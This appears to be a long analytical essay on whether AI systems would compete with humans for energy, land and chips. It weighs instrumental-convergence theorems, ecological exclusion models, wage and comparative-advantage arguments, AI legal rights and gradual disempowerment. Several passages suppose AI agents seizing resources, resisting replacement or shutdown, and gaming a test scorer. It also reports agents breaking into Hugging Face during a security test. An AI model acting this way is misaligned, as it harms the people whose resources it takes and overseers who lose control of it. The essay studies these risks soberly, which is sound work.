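Suppose humans live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and let $u$ be the most utility it can achieve elsewhere without that region's resources. If the agent can gather those resources without a net loss of resources, and they would let it achieve more than $u$ elsewhere, then every optimal plan gathers at least some of them. This is because the agent loses nothing it values in the humans' region and gains something elsewhere, so it can improve on any plan that leaves the resources alone. If the agent cares a little about the region, so that the region's state can change its utility by at most $\Delta u$, it still takes resources whenever they let it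 achieve more than $u + \Delta u$ elsewhere.

A small example shows when the agent takes the resources and when it doesn't. Suppose the agent owns 10 units of energy and can turn each unit into one paperclip. The humans' region holds another 6 units.

| What the agent does | Cost in energy | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the region alone | 0 | 10 |
| Takes the 6 units against weak defences | 2 | 14 |
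| Takes the 6 units against strong defences | 8 | 8 |
| Buys the 6 units | 1 | 15 |

If nobody is selling, the agent takes the energy only when the defences are weak. Even then, it would leave the energy alone if it valued an undisturbed human region as much as 5 paperclips, but not if it valued the region at only 3. When people sell at a price of 1, the agent does better by buying the energy than by taking it or leaving it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect powerful agents to trade on such terms, but only while they gain more from trade than from force.

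The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, abundance elsewhere doesn't protect humanity, because the agent can gather energy both in the asteroid belt and on Earth. It would leave Earth's resources alone only if gathering them used more resources than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely, since a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold about 100 million more.

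Two assumptions make this conclusion easier to reach. The first is that the agent can act everywhere at once, so a campaign on Earth doesn't delay its work in space unless the modeller counts time or attention as a resource. The second is that the agent cares only about the final state, so a hundred-year detour doesn't matter to it. The theorem shows that the agent will take something from the region, but not that it will take everything.

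The stripping comes from a more specific example, in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and it tries to get as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If there are enough 0s to convert elsewhere, it destroys all the digits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it cares about, it leaves at most one 0. Inhabitants who liked their pattern of digits would lose it in either case. An agent's concern for a region therefore protects the people there only if the agent cares about roughly what they care about.

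### Useful to have, not always worth getting

According to Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the claim behind these theorems is that many kinds of agents would find power useful for their goals and will therefore pursue it. Gallow disputes the step from finding power useful to pursuing it. A billion dollars would help most people with whatever they want to do, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, it would be irrational for an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible to stop and develop new technology first.

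Gallow tests the claim on an imaginary superintelligence whose desires we know nothing about, by drawing its desires at random, without favouring any, and calculating which choices it will probably make. In a single decision between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one act is to gather resources and the other is to do nothing. With three or more acts, it is biased towards those whose consequences are more certain. In sequences of decisions, Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and concludes that rationality by itself gives at best weak support to the fear that superintelligence would end in catastrophe.

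Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent cares how it gets a result. Gallow says that Benson-Tilsen and Soares, along with several others, assume it doesn't. Suppose an agent can take some computer chips without giving anything up. With the chips it can bring about any one of five results, one of which is impossible without them. If it cares only about results, taking the chips is never worse and sometimes better. But if it also cares whether it took them, there are nine possible histories to compare, five with the chips and four without. If its desires are random, each history is equally likely to be its favourite, so the probability that it takes the chips is 5/9, or about 56%.

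Real AI systems probably lie between these cases. A developer who rewards only results pushes a system towards the first case. One who also penalises theft gives the system a non-random desire about how it gets those results. Gallow mentions, but does not pursue, the point that a system trained for a task may well want to do that task. This seems important, because people mostly want AI to produce things like profit, software and research, and money and computing power help with all of these. Gallow's results refute the idea that rationality alone leads almost any agent to seek resources, but they leave open whether the goals people find useful would lead an AI to do so.

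Other critics attack different parts of the argument. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, which could be making success more probable or fitting the goal in some other way. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. That would weaken one item on Bostrom's list, but an agent whose goals may later change could still take someone else's energy now.

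Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which can seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may care a little about people elsewhere. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a little concern is enough to restrain an AI only when it also has little to gain.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the claim again and finds at least some truth in it. But he thinks it may be of limited use for prediction, partly because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give, as might be the case in a choice between money and political influence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are more optimistic about prediction. They note that people can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner even though they can't predict its next move.

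### What has to be true of the agent

These arguments, for and against, suggest when an agent would have a real reason to take scarce resources.

An AI that had not evolved would compete for resources only if having more of them helped it achieve its goal. More resources would hardly help it get one quart of milk, but they would help it earn as much money as possible. A modest goal can also become open-ended if the AI keeps trying to make success more certain. After delivering the milk, for example, it might keep buying better cameras to check that it had. The goal would also have to leave out, or give little weight to, people's need for the same resources and their objections to how the AI gets them.

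The agent's planning horizon must be long enough for the investment to pay off. Suppose an agent completes one unit of work a day. It could spend 10 days acquiring more chips and then complete 1.5 units a day. Over $T$ days the detour is worthwhile if

$$1.5\,(T - 10) > T$$

which means that $T$ must be more than 30. If the task ends after 20 days, the detour reduces the agent's output from 20 units to 15. If it lasts 60 days, the detour raises output from 60 units to 75. Agents that do short jobs therefore have little reason to gather chips, and giving them longer jobs could create one without any change in their goals.

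Finally, the agent needs an opportunity. It must have access to the resource or be able to get it, and its chance of success must justify the effort and the risk of someone stopping it. An agent with no bank account or internet connection has few opportunities, but people give agents accounts and connections because these make the agents more useful.

### Would real systems see the opportunity?

Heylighen thinks the argument fails because no real system could do the necessary calculations. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly $30^{60}$, or $4 \times 10^{88}$, sequences to consider. The real world has no such limit, so an AI trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for an endless list of them, including termites, rust, software bugs and meteorites. Humans and language models cope with this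 by considering only what seems relevant, and he thinks they rely on their values for much of that filtering. He concludes that a system driven by a single goal couldn't be intelligent enough to be dangerous.

His own example counts against the last step of his argument, because chess programs examine only a tiny fraction of those sequences and still beat every grandmaster. Similarly, an agent doesn't have to foresee every obstacle to detect that somebody is about to turn it off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that perfect maximisation is impossible in practice, and admit that their model can't show when a limited agent would start to behave this way. But they expect a powerful system that only approximates perfect maximisation to take the same resources if it can work out how. The number of possibilities is a good reason to doubt that any AI could optimise the whole universe, but a much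 weaker reason to doubt that one could find useful computer chips.

Heylighen also argues that language models have absorbed human values along with human knowledge. They build an answer from steps that would be plausible in human writing, so on this view a model planning a paperclip factory would never propose human bodies as raw material. That is probably right about such a bizarre plan, but people also write a great deal about theft, fraud and conquest, often from the point of view of those who gain by them. Heylighen calls it highly unlikely that the training texts would include plans for crimes, but this seems doubtful given how many crime novels there are.

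Further training can also change which steps a system is likely to take. Developers reinforce responses that succeed, so a trick that earns a high score can become common even if it was rare in the original training text. Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that raises its score without doing what its designers intended.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026 had not acquired a drive for conquest through open-ended selection. If METR is right that they were trying to understand the test's scorer, their behaviour fits the instrumental argument better, since such information is useful to an agent whatever the test is about. Self-Aware Systems listed breaking in among the ways that such systems would be motivated to acquire information. But a security test is where one would most expect agents to try breaking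 into things, and information is a different kind of resource from energy or land. The incident is good evidence that a system can go well beyond its instructions to reach a goal, but only weak evidence that systems with very different goals would all start gathering scarce resources.

### How independent the two arguments are

The evolutionary argument applies to a population, even if none of its members plans anything. Tierra's parasites, for example, lived off their neighbours without having goals. The instrumental argument applies even to a single agent that plans ahead and has no rivals or successors. Stopping all selection among AI systems would therefore remove only the evolutionary reason to expect competition for resources. Building systems without long-term goals would remove only the instrumental reason, because such systems could still evolve.

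An agent that seeks energy only as a means to a goal has no reason to continue once it reaches the goal or energy becomes too hard to get. An evolved urge can persist even when it serves no purpose, as when an animal eats a sweet fruit that happens to be poisonous. Stronger defences might therefore be enough to deter the first kind of agent, but people would have to breed or train the urge out of a system that had evolved it.

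In practice, though, each process could trigger the other. Companies tend to keep agents that can finish long tasks without help, and these agents have the longest planning horizons and the most access to money and machines. Customers' choices could therefore create the conditions under which the instrumental argument applies, even if no customer wanted an agent that seeks resources.

Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence but shares Müller and colleagues' worry about AI agents that copy themselves with variation. An agent might start doing so only as a means to another goal. For example, it might acquire computing power to finish a task and use it to run altered copies of itself.

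## Could humans survive if AI systems bid for the same resources?

If AI systems came to seek energy, land and machines, either because selection favoured the systems that acquired them or because resources help with their goals, they would compete with people for the things people live on. Ecologists have studied how such competition ends between species, and economists have studied how it ends between workers and machines. The two fields largely agree about when the weaker party disappears, but economists also consider property ownership, a protection that plants and animals lack.

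### When one population drives out another

The standard model of competition between two species is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. For $H$ humans and $A$ AI systems, they are

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = r_H H\left(1 - \frac{H + aA}{K_H}\right)$$

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = r_A A\left(1 - \frac{A + bH}{K_A}\right)$$

$K_H$ is the number of humans the available resources could support if there were no AI systems, and $K_A$ is the number of AI systems they could support if there were no humans. The two $r$'s are the rates at which each population grows while it is small. The number $a$ measures how much one AI system takes from humans. If $a$ is 0.5, two AI systems use what one human would need. The number $b$ likewise measures how much one human takes from AI systems.

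If $aK_A > K_H$, AI systems at their maximum number, $K_A$, leave no room for humans. If $bK_H < K_A$, even humans at their maximum number, $K_H$, still leave room for AI systems. When both conditions hold, the AI population rises to $K_A$ and the human population falls to zero, however many humans there were at the start. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. If $aK_A < K_H$, humans survive.

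Suppose the Earth could support 10 billion humans or 30 billion AI systems, and one human uses as much of the resources AI systems need as one AI system does ($b = 1$). If $a$ is 0.5, then $aK_A$ is 15 billion and humans die out. If $a$ is 0.1, then $aK_A$ is 3 billion and the populations settle at about 7.8 billion humans and 22 billion AI systems.

The growth rates appear in neither condition, so they affect how long the contest takes but not whether humans can survive at the end of it. When both populations live on one scarce resource, the outcome depends on how little of it each can get by on. The ecologist David Tilman predicted that the species able to survive at the lowest level of the resource would win, and many experiments with plankton have matched his prediction. Two species can coexist on two resources if each can get by on less of one of them than its competitor can.

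The answer depends a lot on how far humans and AI systems need the same resources. The biologist Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, argues that their needs are very different. People need water and oxygen, and their crops need carbon dioxide, but all three damage machines. Machines also tolerate more radiation and a much wider range of temperatures. Places that suit humans are common on Earth, while places that suit machines are scarce here but abundant on the Moon and Mars. He concludes that competition might be small if AI is intelligent enough to see the benefit of leaving Earth.

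This point is fair for the distant future but less reassuring for the next few decades. The power stations, chip factories and repair crews are all on Earth, and protecting a computer from rain costs far less than sending it to Mars. Machines could also use both places, as the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model does. A small overlap in resource needs is enough to exclude humans if there are enough AI systems. If each one took only a ten-thousandth of what a person needs, just over 100 trillion of them would leave no room for the 10 billion humans in the example.

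Humans and AI systems would compete mostly for energy and land. A field can hold either wheat or solar panels, and the food supply also needs energy for fertiliser, tractors and refrigeration.

The equations, though, assume that each population takes whatever it can reach. In a market, a person who owns a field or can pay the rent keeps it, even if a machine would use it better. Whether humans would be crowded out therefore also depends on what they would earn and own.

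### Wages when machines can do every job

Machines have been taking over human jobs for two centuries, yet wages have risen. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents a model that explains this and predicts when wages would stop rising. Jobs complement each other, so a computer that does the accounts well makes a salesman's work more valuable. But a computer that can also sell competes with him directly. Wages rise while the complementary effect is stronger than the competition, and can fall once the competition is stronger.

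In his simplest version, the economy's output is

$$Y = T L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the level of technology, $L$ is labour, $M$ is ordinary computers, $K$ is all other capital, and the exponents measure how much each input contributes. Labour is the sum of human labour $H$ and the labour $U$ of machines that can do anything a worker can. While such machines cost too much to build, $U$ is zero and the wage is $\alpha Y/H$. It is proportional to output per person, so workers get richer as the economy grows.

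Once machine workers become worth building, investors keep adding them until each one earns just enough to justify its cost. A human who does the same work can't charge more than the machine, so the wage then follows the price of computers. Hanson assumed this price halves every two years. If the cost of living stayed the same, a worker who started on ten times the income needed to survive would, in less than seven years, earn too little to live on.

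The economy as a whole would boom. With parameters that Hanson considered conservative, growth goes from 4.3% a year to 45%, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. In a version of the model where computers take over one type of job after another, their share of job types could rise from 25% to 75% in four years. This assumes that output per person grows by 22% a year during that time and that the human advantage differs only threefold between those jobs.

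Hanson described an exception. Customers may want some services only from a human, perhaps for status. If they keep spending a fixed share of their income on these services, wages rise with the economy again, even though machines do nearly everything else.

*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* makes the more general point that capital might be able to replace workers entirely and still produce more with their help. One simple example is the production function $Y = K + \sqrt{KL}$. This economy can run without workers, but each worker's wage is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{K/L}$, which grows with the amount of capital. With 100 units of capital per worker, the wage is 5 units of output, or about 4.5% of everything produced. With 10,000 units, the wage is ten times higher, at 50 units, but labour's share of output falls to about 0.5%.

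Wages under full automation therefore depend on whether an extra human still adds to output when machines are already plentiful, and economists can't yet observe that.

### When the price of land and energy rises

Even a high wage can't keep someone alive if food costs more. Hanson's equation includes capital, which people can build more of, but it has no separate term for energy or land, and people can't build more land. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that humans could slowly lose influence over their own societies, builds on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on AI's economic effects. Their argument about scarce inputs is a modern version of Malthus's.

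It compares how humans and AI systems use goods to make more of themselves. Raising a child takes about as much food and space as it ever did, but the computing power a dollar buys has been growing for decades. AI systems also keep getting better at producing things. If AI systems have no owners and work for themselves, they can earn more than humans and multiply at lower cost.

People would probably enjoy the early stages, when AI systems would mostly want materials that people have little use for, such as silicon, and would sell their services cheaply. As their numbers grew, they would start to bid for land and energy as well. If the prices of food, heating and rent tripled, a worker who earns 100 a week and spends 40 on them would need 120, and couldn't survive on the same wage even if computers and films were practically free.

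The human population could shrink without a famine. People already choose how many children to have, and many might decide they could no longer afford the space and schooling for two. If that went on for long enough, humans would die out, which is also how competitive exclusion ends for the losing species.

This argument has two gaps. First, technology might postpone the shortage, for example by getting energy from beyond the Earth. Second, higher rents make landowners richer, and a government can tax land without reducing the amount of it. So the rent increases that ruin tenants could support everyone if the right people own the land or the state taxes it.

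### The dispute about comparative advantage

Economists widely recognise that a party that is worse at everything can still gain from trade by specialising in whatever it is least bad at. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Smith (2024) applied this to AI and argued that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at all of them.

His reason is that computing power will always be limited, so using it for one thing means giving up another. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce \$1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or \$2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only \$200. It still makes sense to let the human see the patient, because using the computing power for that would mean giving up \$2,000 of engineering. Cheaper computers wouldn't change this, he says, because a richer society would find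 more uses for them.

An example with energy shows what the argument proves and where it can fail. There are two goods, A and B.

| Producer | A per hour | or B per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI using one kilowatt | 100 | 50 |
| Human | 1 | 2 |

Suppose that in an hour a human can make 1 unit of good A or 2 units of good B, while an AI can make 100 A or 50 B. The AI is better at making both, but it gives up 2 A for every B it makes, while the human gives up only half an A, so the human should make B. If AI systems make most of both goods, one B will sell for about 2 A. The human can then make 2 B in an hour and trade them for about 4 A, instead of making 1 A alone.

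Now suppose that keeping the human alive also takes one kilowatt, counting the energy needed to grow food and heat a home. An AI's operator can use that kilowatt to produce 50 B an hour, so the operator can pay up to 50 B an hour for it. The human produces 2 B an hour and can't pay more than that. If the price of energy settles between those two figures, the human loses the kilowatt. The human still has a comparative advantage in B but can't afford the energy needed to stay alive.

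In a discussion of the essay *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one commenter argued that if AI could do any human job with fewer physical resources than it takes to support a person, humans would have a comparative advantage only in theory. Using those resources to run more AI would be more profitable.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the usual arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but it wasn't always profitable to feed them, and many were slaughtered.

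#### What the example assumes

The bid of 50 B depends on energy being scarce, because otherwise the human and the AI could each have a kilowatt without competing for it. It also depends on AI hardware being cheap and plentiful, because an extra kilowatt is useless without a chip to use it.

The second assumption matters a great deal because if the AI's owner has to pay for each hour of hardware use, they can spend only the remaining money on energy.

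| Cost of AI hardware per hour | Most an AI user can pay for the kilowatt | Can a human paying 2 B keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 B | 50 B | No |
| 40 B | 10 B | No |
| 49 B | 1 B | Yes |

When chips are so scarce that an AI spends nearly all its earnings renting them, a human outbids it for energy despite being far less productive, which is the case Smith has in mind. When chips are cheap, the AI can spend nearly all its earnings outbidding people for energy, as Yudkowsky expects.

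So they disagree less about comparative advantage than about what will be in short supply. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith himself writes that comparative advantage works only if something limits AI that doesn't also limit humans. Computing power could be such a limit, but energy isn't, and he accepts that AI owners might bid up its price until people couldn't afford food. He points to a similar effect of markets in India in the late 1800s, when farms growing cash crops for distant buyers are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. When he reposted the essay two years later, he wrote in a new preface that the real economic danger of AI is that it will take too much land and energy, and that he favours some legal limit on data centres.

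He cites Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that chips will stay scarce. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because newer factories also make better chips, so the price of a given amount of computing power has fallen for decades. Hanson's assumption that this price halves every two years is more relevant. If that trend continued, the table's bottom row wouldn't describe the world for long.

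Smith also discusses *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the pessimistic case of its model, workers do well until machines can perform the last human task, and then wages drop suddenly because labour has become just another kind of capital. Smith stresses that wages don't drop to zero. Labour would therefore still be worth something, but a wage can be well above zero and still be too low to live on.

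Yudkowsky notes that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. He thinks an AI that doesn't care about humans still wouldn't leave one. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had \$170 billion, for \$77, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't pay. He adds that an AI that did care could keep everyone alive on very little energy, since a human body runs on about 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for all of humanity.

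Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the Arnault comparison suggests that abundance elsewhere wouldn't protect us by itself. But it treats the sunlight as something the AI already owns and might give away. Although Arnault won't give a stranger \$77, he doesn't rob strangers, and they can keep their money without selling him anything.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the theory of comparative advantage applies only to those who can refuse to trade. In David Ricardo's original example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine. Trade can't leave either country worse off, because each can refuse and make both goods at home. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he might still put the Portuguese to work at what they did relatively best, but he would decide whether they benefited. Horses never chose to trade with their owners and couldn't opt out, so on this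 view the theory never applied to them. It would apply to humans only if they kept the right to refuse a bargain and enough property to live on without it.

### Living as owners

People who already own the resources they need don't have to outbid AI systems for them. Suppose, in the example above, that a woman owns a permanent right to two kilowatts, and energy costs 50 B per kilowatt-hour. She lives on one kilowatt and sells the other for 50 B an hour, which is 25 times what she could earn by working. The high price makes her rich, while a worker without property would die because he couldn't afford enough energy.

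Hanson reached a similar conclusion. In his model, human income can rise rapidly while wages collapse, if humans keep a constant share of the capital. At 45% growth, a fixed share would roughly double in value every 18 months. On this view, being born without a share should worry people more than losing their jobs.

Humans would find it hard to keep a constant share of wealth, because owners who spend their income fall behind owners who reinvest it, just as a slower-growing lineage falls behind a faster one. Suppose AI-owned wealth grows by 10% a year and human wealth by only 8%, because people spend some of their returns. After 100 years, human wealth is about 2,200 times as large as before, enough to make people rich in manufactured goods. But if the price of land and energy rises by 10% a year along with the rest of the economy, that wealth buys only about 16% as much land and energy as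 it did at the start.

One remedy is to reserve some land and energy for people and forbid them to sell it. As long as they use it themselves, its market price doesn't affect them. The ban matters because AI systems might earn more from a field than any human farmer could and offer a great deal for it, and a person with a short life might prefer the money now. Each sale would be voluntary, but the price wouldn't reflect the effect on the seller's grandchildren. Because people use up energy as they live, the energy reserve would have to be a permanent right to a certain amount each year rather than a fixed stock.

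Such a reserve needn't be large compared with the whole economy. If people need only a small part of the available energy, the AI systems would give up little by leaving that part to them. But people would need someone to enforce their ownership. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, which would have benefited both sides, but the Europeans often gained more by taking it.

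Property rights may last longer than this example suggests. AI systems that trade with each other would need courts, contracts and records of who owns what, and a court that let the strong rob humans might later let them rob weaker AI systems too. The many weaker systems would therefore have a motive to defend property rights for everyone, including humans. But a society can protect one group's property and not another's, as slave-owning societies did for free people. AI systems could likewise protect only their own property, since they could reliably tell each other apart from humans.

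### Would legal rights for AI protect humans?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose bringing AI systems into the legal system to protect people. Their proposal concerns systems that can pursue long-term plans as well as humans can and have goals that people don't share.

Today such a system would be a company's property. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40%, the company would do better to replace it with one that overlapped by 80%. The AI would expect this and have a reason to resist, and its resistance would give people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein argue that the two sides are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the human payoff first.

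| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The same is true for the AI, so both attack and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Salib and Goldstein think some obvious legal fixes would fail. Threatening to punish a misbehaving AI adds little deterrence, because the AI already expects people to switch it off. As AI systems become more powerful, people can't credibly promise to respect a right not to be switched off, and such a right helps the AI only by harming humans about as much.

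"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. No court could enforce a treaty in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to hold the winner to account. But courts could enforce billions of small deals, such as one in which people provide computing power in return for a cancer treatment. Each deal would leave both parties a little better off, which would give them a reason to avoid a war that would end all future deals.

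Suppose this trade is worth 5 to each side as long as both keep the peace. The top-left payoffs become 8 and 8, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4, so neither side gains by breaking the peace. But if humans expect the AI to attack, attacking still gets them 1 instead of 0. In this version, trade makes peace stable once both sides trust each other, but mistrust could still start a war.

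The result also depends on humans having something worthwhile to sell. In the energy example, AI users gain only 3 A an hour by trading with a human, even if the human accepts the lowest price that makes trade worthwhile, while the human's kilowatt is worth 100 A an hour to them. An AI that could easily take the kilowatt would therefore gain more by taking it than by trading. Peace would then depend on how much AIs would lose by fighting humans, or on humans offering something more valuable than B.

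Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have something to sell for longer than many people think. People may remain better than AI at some valuable activities, and if not, they may still have a comparative advantage. But as already described, a comparative advantage is only useful to someone who can afford to live. Salib and Goldstein don't claim that these rights would be sufficient. They want them to be a foundation for legal duties on AI systems, since a court can take property away from an AI that owns it.

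Their game leaves out one risk of property rights. AI systems could buy energy, chips and land for themselves, perhaps to run more copies. Today every bid for a data centre ultimately comes from people, who also want food and houses. The proposal might therefore reduce the danger of war while making it easier for AI systems to crowd humans out peacefully. A reserve of resources that people can't sell would partly address this, and seems compatible with the proposal.

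### Who would enforce the rules

Owning resources can protect humans only if laws favour them and a state is willing to enforce those laws. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose both, even if AI improves only step by step and no system is openly hostile. Ordinary incentives could erode human influence over the economy, the state and other important systems until the loss became a permanent catastrophe.

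A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. It also needs people to staff its offices and fight its wars, and they can strike, resign or refuse to shoot. If AI systems did the work and ran the police, and taxes on their owners funded the state, a government could ignore most of the population without much loss. People might keep the vote while politicians relied on AI to write the laws, shape public opinion and decide what was practical. Even without a sudden repeal of property rights, humans could end up with less every decade through measures that might each look reasonable, such as a tax on idle land or a compulsory purchase for a power line.

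*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler route in which AI becomes widely used, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic needs. Society would have to do much of the prevention late in that sequence, by managing how it adopts AI and making sure people still get what they need. This is a weakness because people who have already lost their jobs have less bargaining power when they ask for help.

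Governments don't usually let their citizens starve. Smith expects most of them to limit AI's use of energy or tax its owners if human lives are at stake, and he thinks a few owners with robot armies probably couldn't overthrow them. Pensioners also show that a group can keep its income and political influence without working. But they have children and former colleagues who do work, and they live in countries that were built when the state needed nearly everyone. Their example is evidence that people without jobs can be safe in a society of human workers, but not necessarily in one that hardly needs humans.

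Another reply is that scenarios in which humans gradually lose power take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. If progress stalled while AI still needed many people to build and supervise it, those people would keep their bargaining power. Similarly, the table of hardware costs shows that humans could keep their energy for as long as AI remained expensive to run.

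The slow pace of the process could also help by giving people time to notice what is happening. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't treat the outcome as inevitable, but it calls for extensive measures, including international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new research on how to strengthen human influence. A right to land and energy that people can't sell is one of the more modest measures. Legislators could pass it now, while AI systems own nothing and governments still depend on the people it would protect.

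## Could dependence on humans make AI systems helpful rather than rivals?

Legal rights to land and energy need someone to enforce them, but AI systems that couldn't survive without humans might have their own reason to spare them. The English writer Samuel Butler made this argument about machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863. He predicted that machines would come to rule the Earth and keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. But machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and build their successors, so he thought "it is reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly".

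Butler saw that this protection might end, because machines would depend entirely on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, which he thought was a long way off. Dependence also doesn't rule out harm. In his examples, farmers depend on sheep and so keep breeding them, but they also eat them. Butler answered that machines couldn't eat us. Yet by the end of the letter he was calling for the destruction of every machine, so either his own reassurance didn't convince him or he wasn't entirely serious.

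In what biologists call mutualism, two populations benefit each other. The Lotka–Volterra equations for competition can describe this if the numbers $a$ and $b$ are negative, because each population then enlarges the other. Suppose again that the Earth could support 10 billion humans without AI systems, or 30 billion AI systems without humans. If $a$ is −0.1 and $b$ is −1, the populations settle at about 14.4 billion humans and 44.4 billion AI systems. But the equations assume that both sides help, and don't explain why an AI system that helps people would leave more successors than a rival that leaves the helping to others.

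Lo and Zhao (2026) propose a reason in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a preprint from November that has not been peer reviewed. They disclose that ChatGPT and Claude provided several of the derivations and prepared drafts, which Lo and Zhao reviewed and edited. Anyone who knows some calculus can check the central formula, but the longer proofs have had little outside scrutiny.

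### Helping as insurance

In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI lineage consists of many instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of an AI model. Each cycle of training and deployment lasts between three months and a year. In every cycle, an instance can spend all its earnings on creating more instances, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behaviour, or give up part of them to provide a service to people, such as public health work. They call the second choice alignment, using the word only for a system's behaviour and not for its goals. The inherited trait is the share of a lineage's instances that help people.

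Helping people slows an AI lineage's growth. It may also make people better able to support AI systems, but lineages that never help benefit from this just as much, so it gives the helpful lineage no advantage. Helping can become an advantage when many copies fail at once. Copies of one model have the same weights and often run in the same data centres, so a software fault, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown can stop all of them. If people then prefer to restart the helpful instances, the helpful lineage recovers better, which can make up for its slower growth in normal cycles.

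The model needs these quantities:

- $f$ is the share of a lineage's instances that help.
- $p$ is the probability that a cycle brings a shared failure.
- $c$ is the fraction of its earnings that an instance gives up by helping.
- $s$ is the probability that people restart a helpful instance after a failure. They restart a self-directed one with probability $1-s$. If $s$ is 1/2 they have no preference, and if $s$ is 1 they target their repairs perfectly.
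- $r = 2s-1$ is the difference between those two probabilities.
- $h_H$ is the number of successors that an instance gains after a failure if people restart it.
- $h_A$ is the number it leaves after a failure without any human help.

Suppose failures occur in 2% of cycles ($p = 0.02$) and helping costs 10% of earnings ($c = 0.10$). People restart only helpful instances, each of which leaves one successor, and no instance can restart itself. On average, a lineage has one failure in 50 cycles. The table compares different lineages over 50 such cycles with a self-directed lineage that had no failure.

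| Share that helps | Left after the failure | Left after paying for help in 49 normal cycles | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 61% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 37% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure. The one that always helps loses nothing to the failure but grows so slowly the rest of the time that most of the others overtake it. A lineage does best when a fifth of its instances help.

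More generally, selection favours the lineage that multiplies fastest in the long run, as in Harris's model, and here that is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. If a self-directed instance leaves $m$ successors in a normal cycle, this average is

$$I(f) = p\ln\left[(1-s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H\right] + (1-p)\ln\left[m(1-cf)\right]$$

The first part covers failures and the second covers normal cycles. Setting the slope to zero gives the share that selection favours when people offer repairs but no other reward:

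$$f^* = \underbrace{\frac{p}{c}}_{\text{hedge}} - \underbrace{(1-p)\frac{1-s}{r}}_{\text{leakage}} - \underbrace{(1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}}_{\text{substitution}}$$

Results below 0 are treated as a share of 0, and results above 1 as a share of 1. The hedge term is the value of the insurance, which rises with the risk of failure and falls with how much an instance gives up to help. Leakage is what self-directed instances gain when people restart them anyway. Substitution is how far instances can recover without people.

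With perfect targeting, $s$ and $r$ are both 1 and the leakage term disappears. If instances can't repair themselves, selection in the example favours a share of 0.02/0.10, or 0.20. If self-repair is a tenth as effective as human repair, the share falls to about 0.10, and if it is about a fifth as effective, the share falls to zero. Mistakes also lower the share, and even without self-repair, selection favours no help unless $s$ is above about 0.86.

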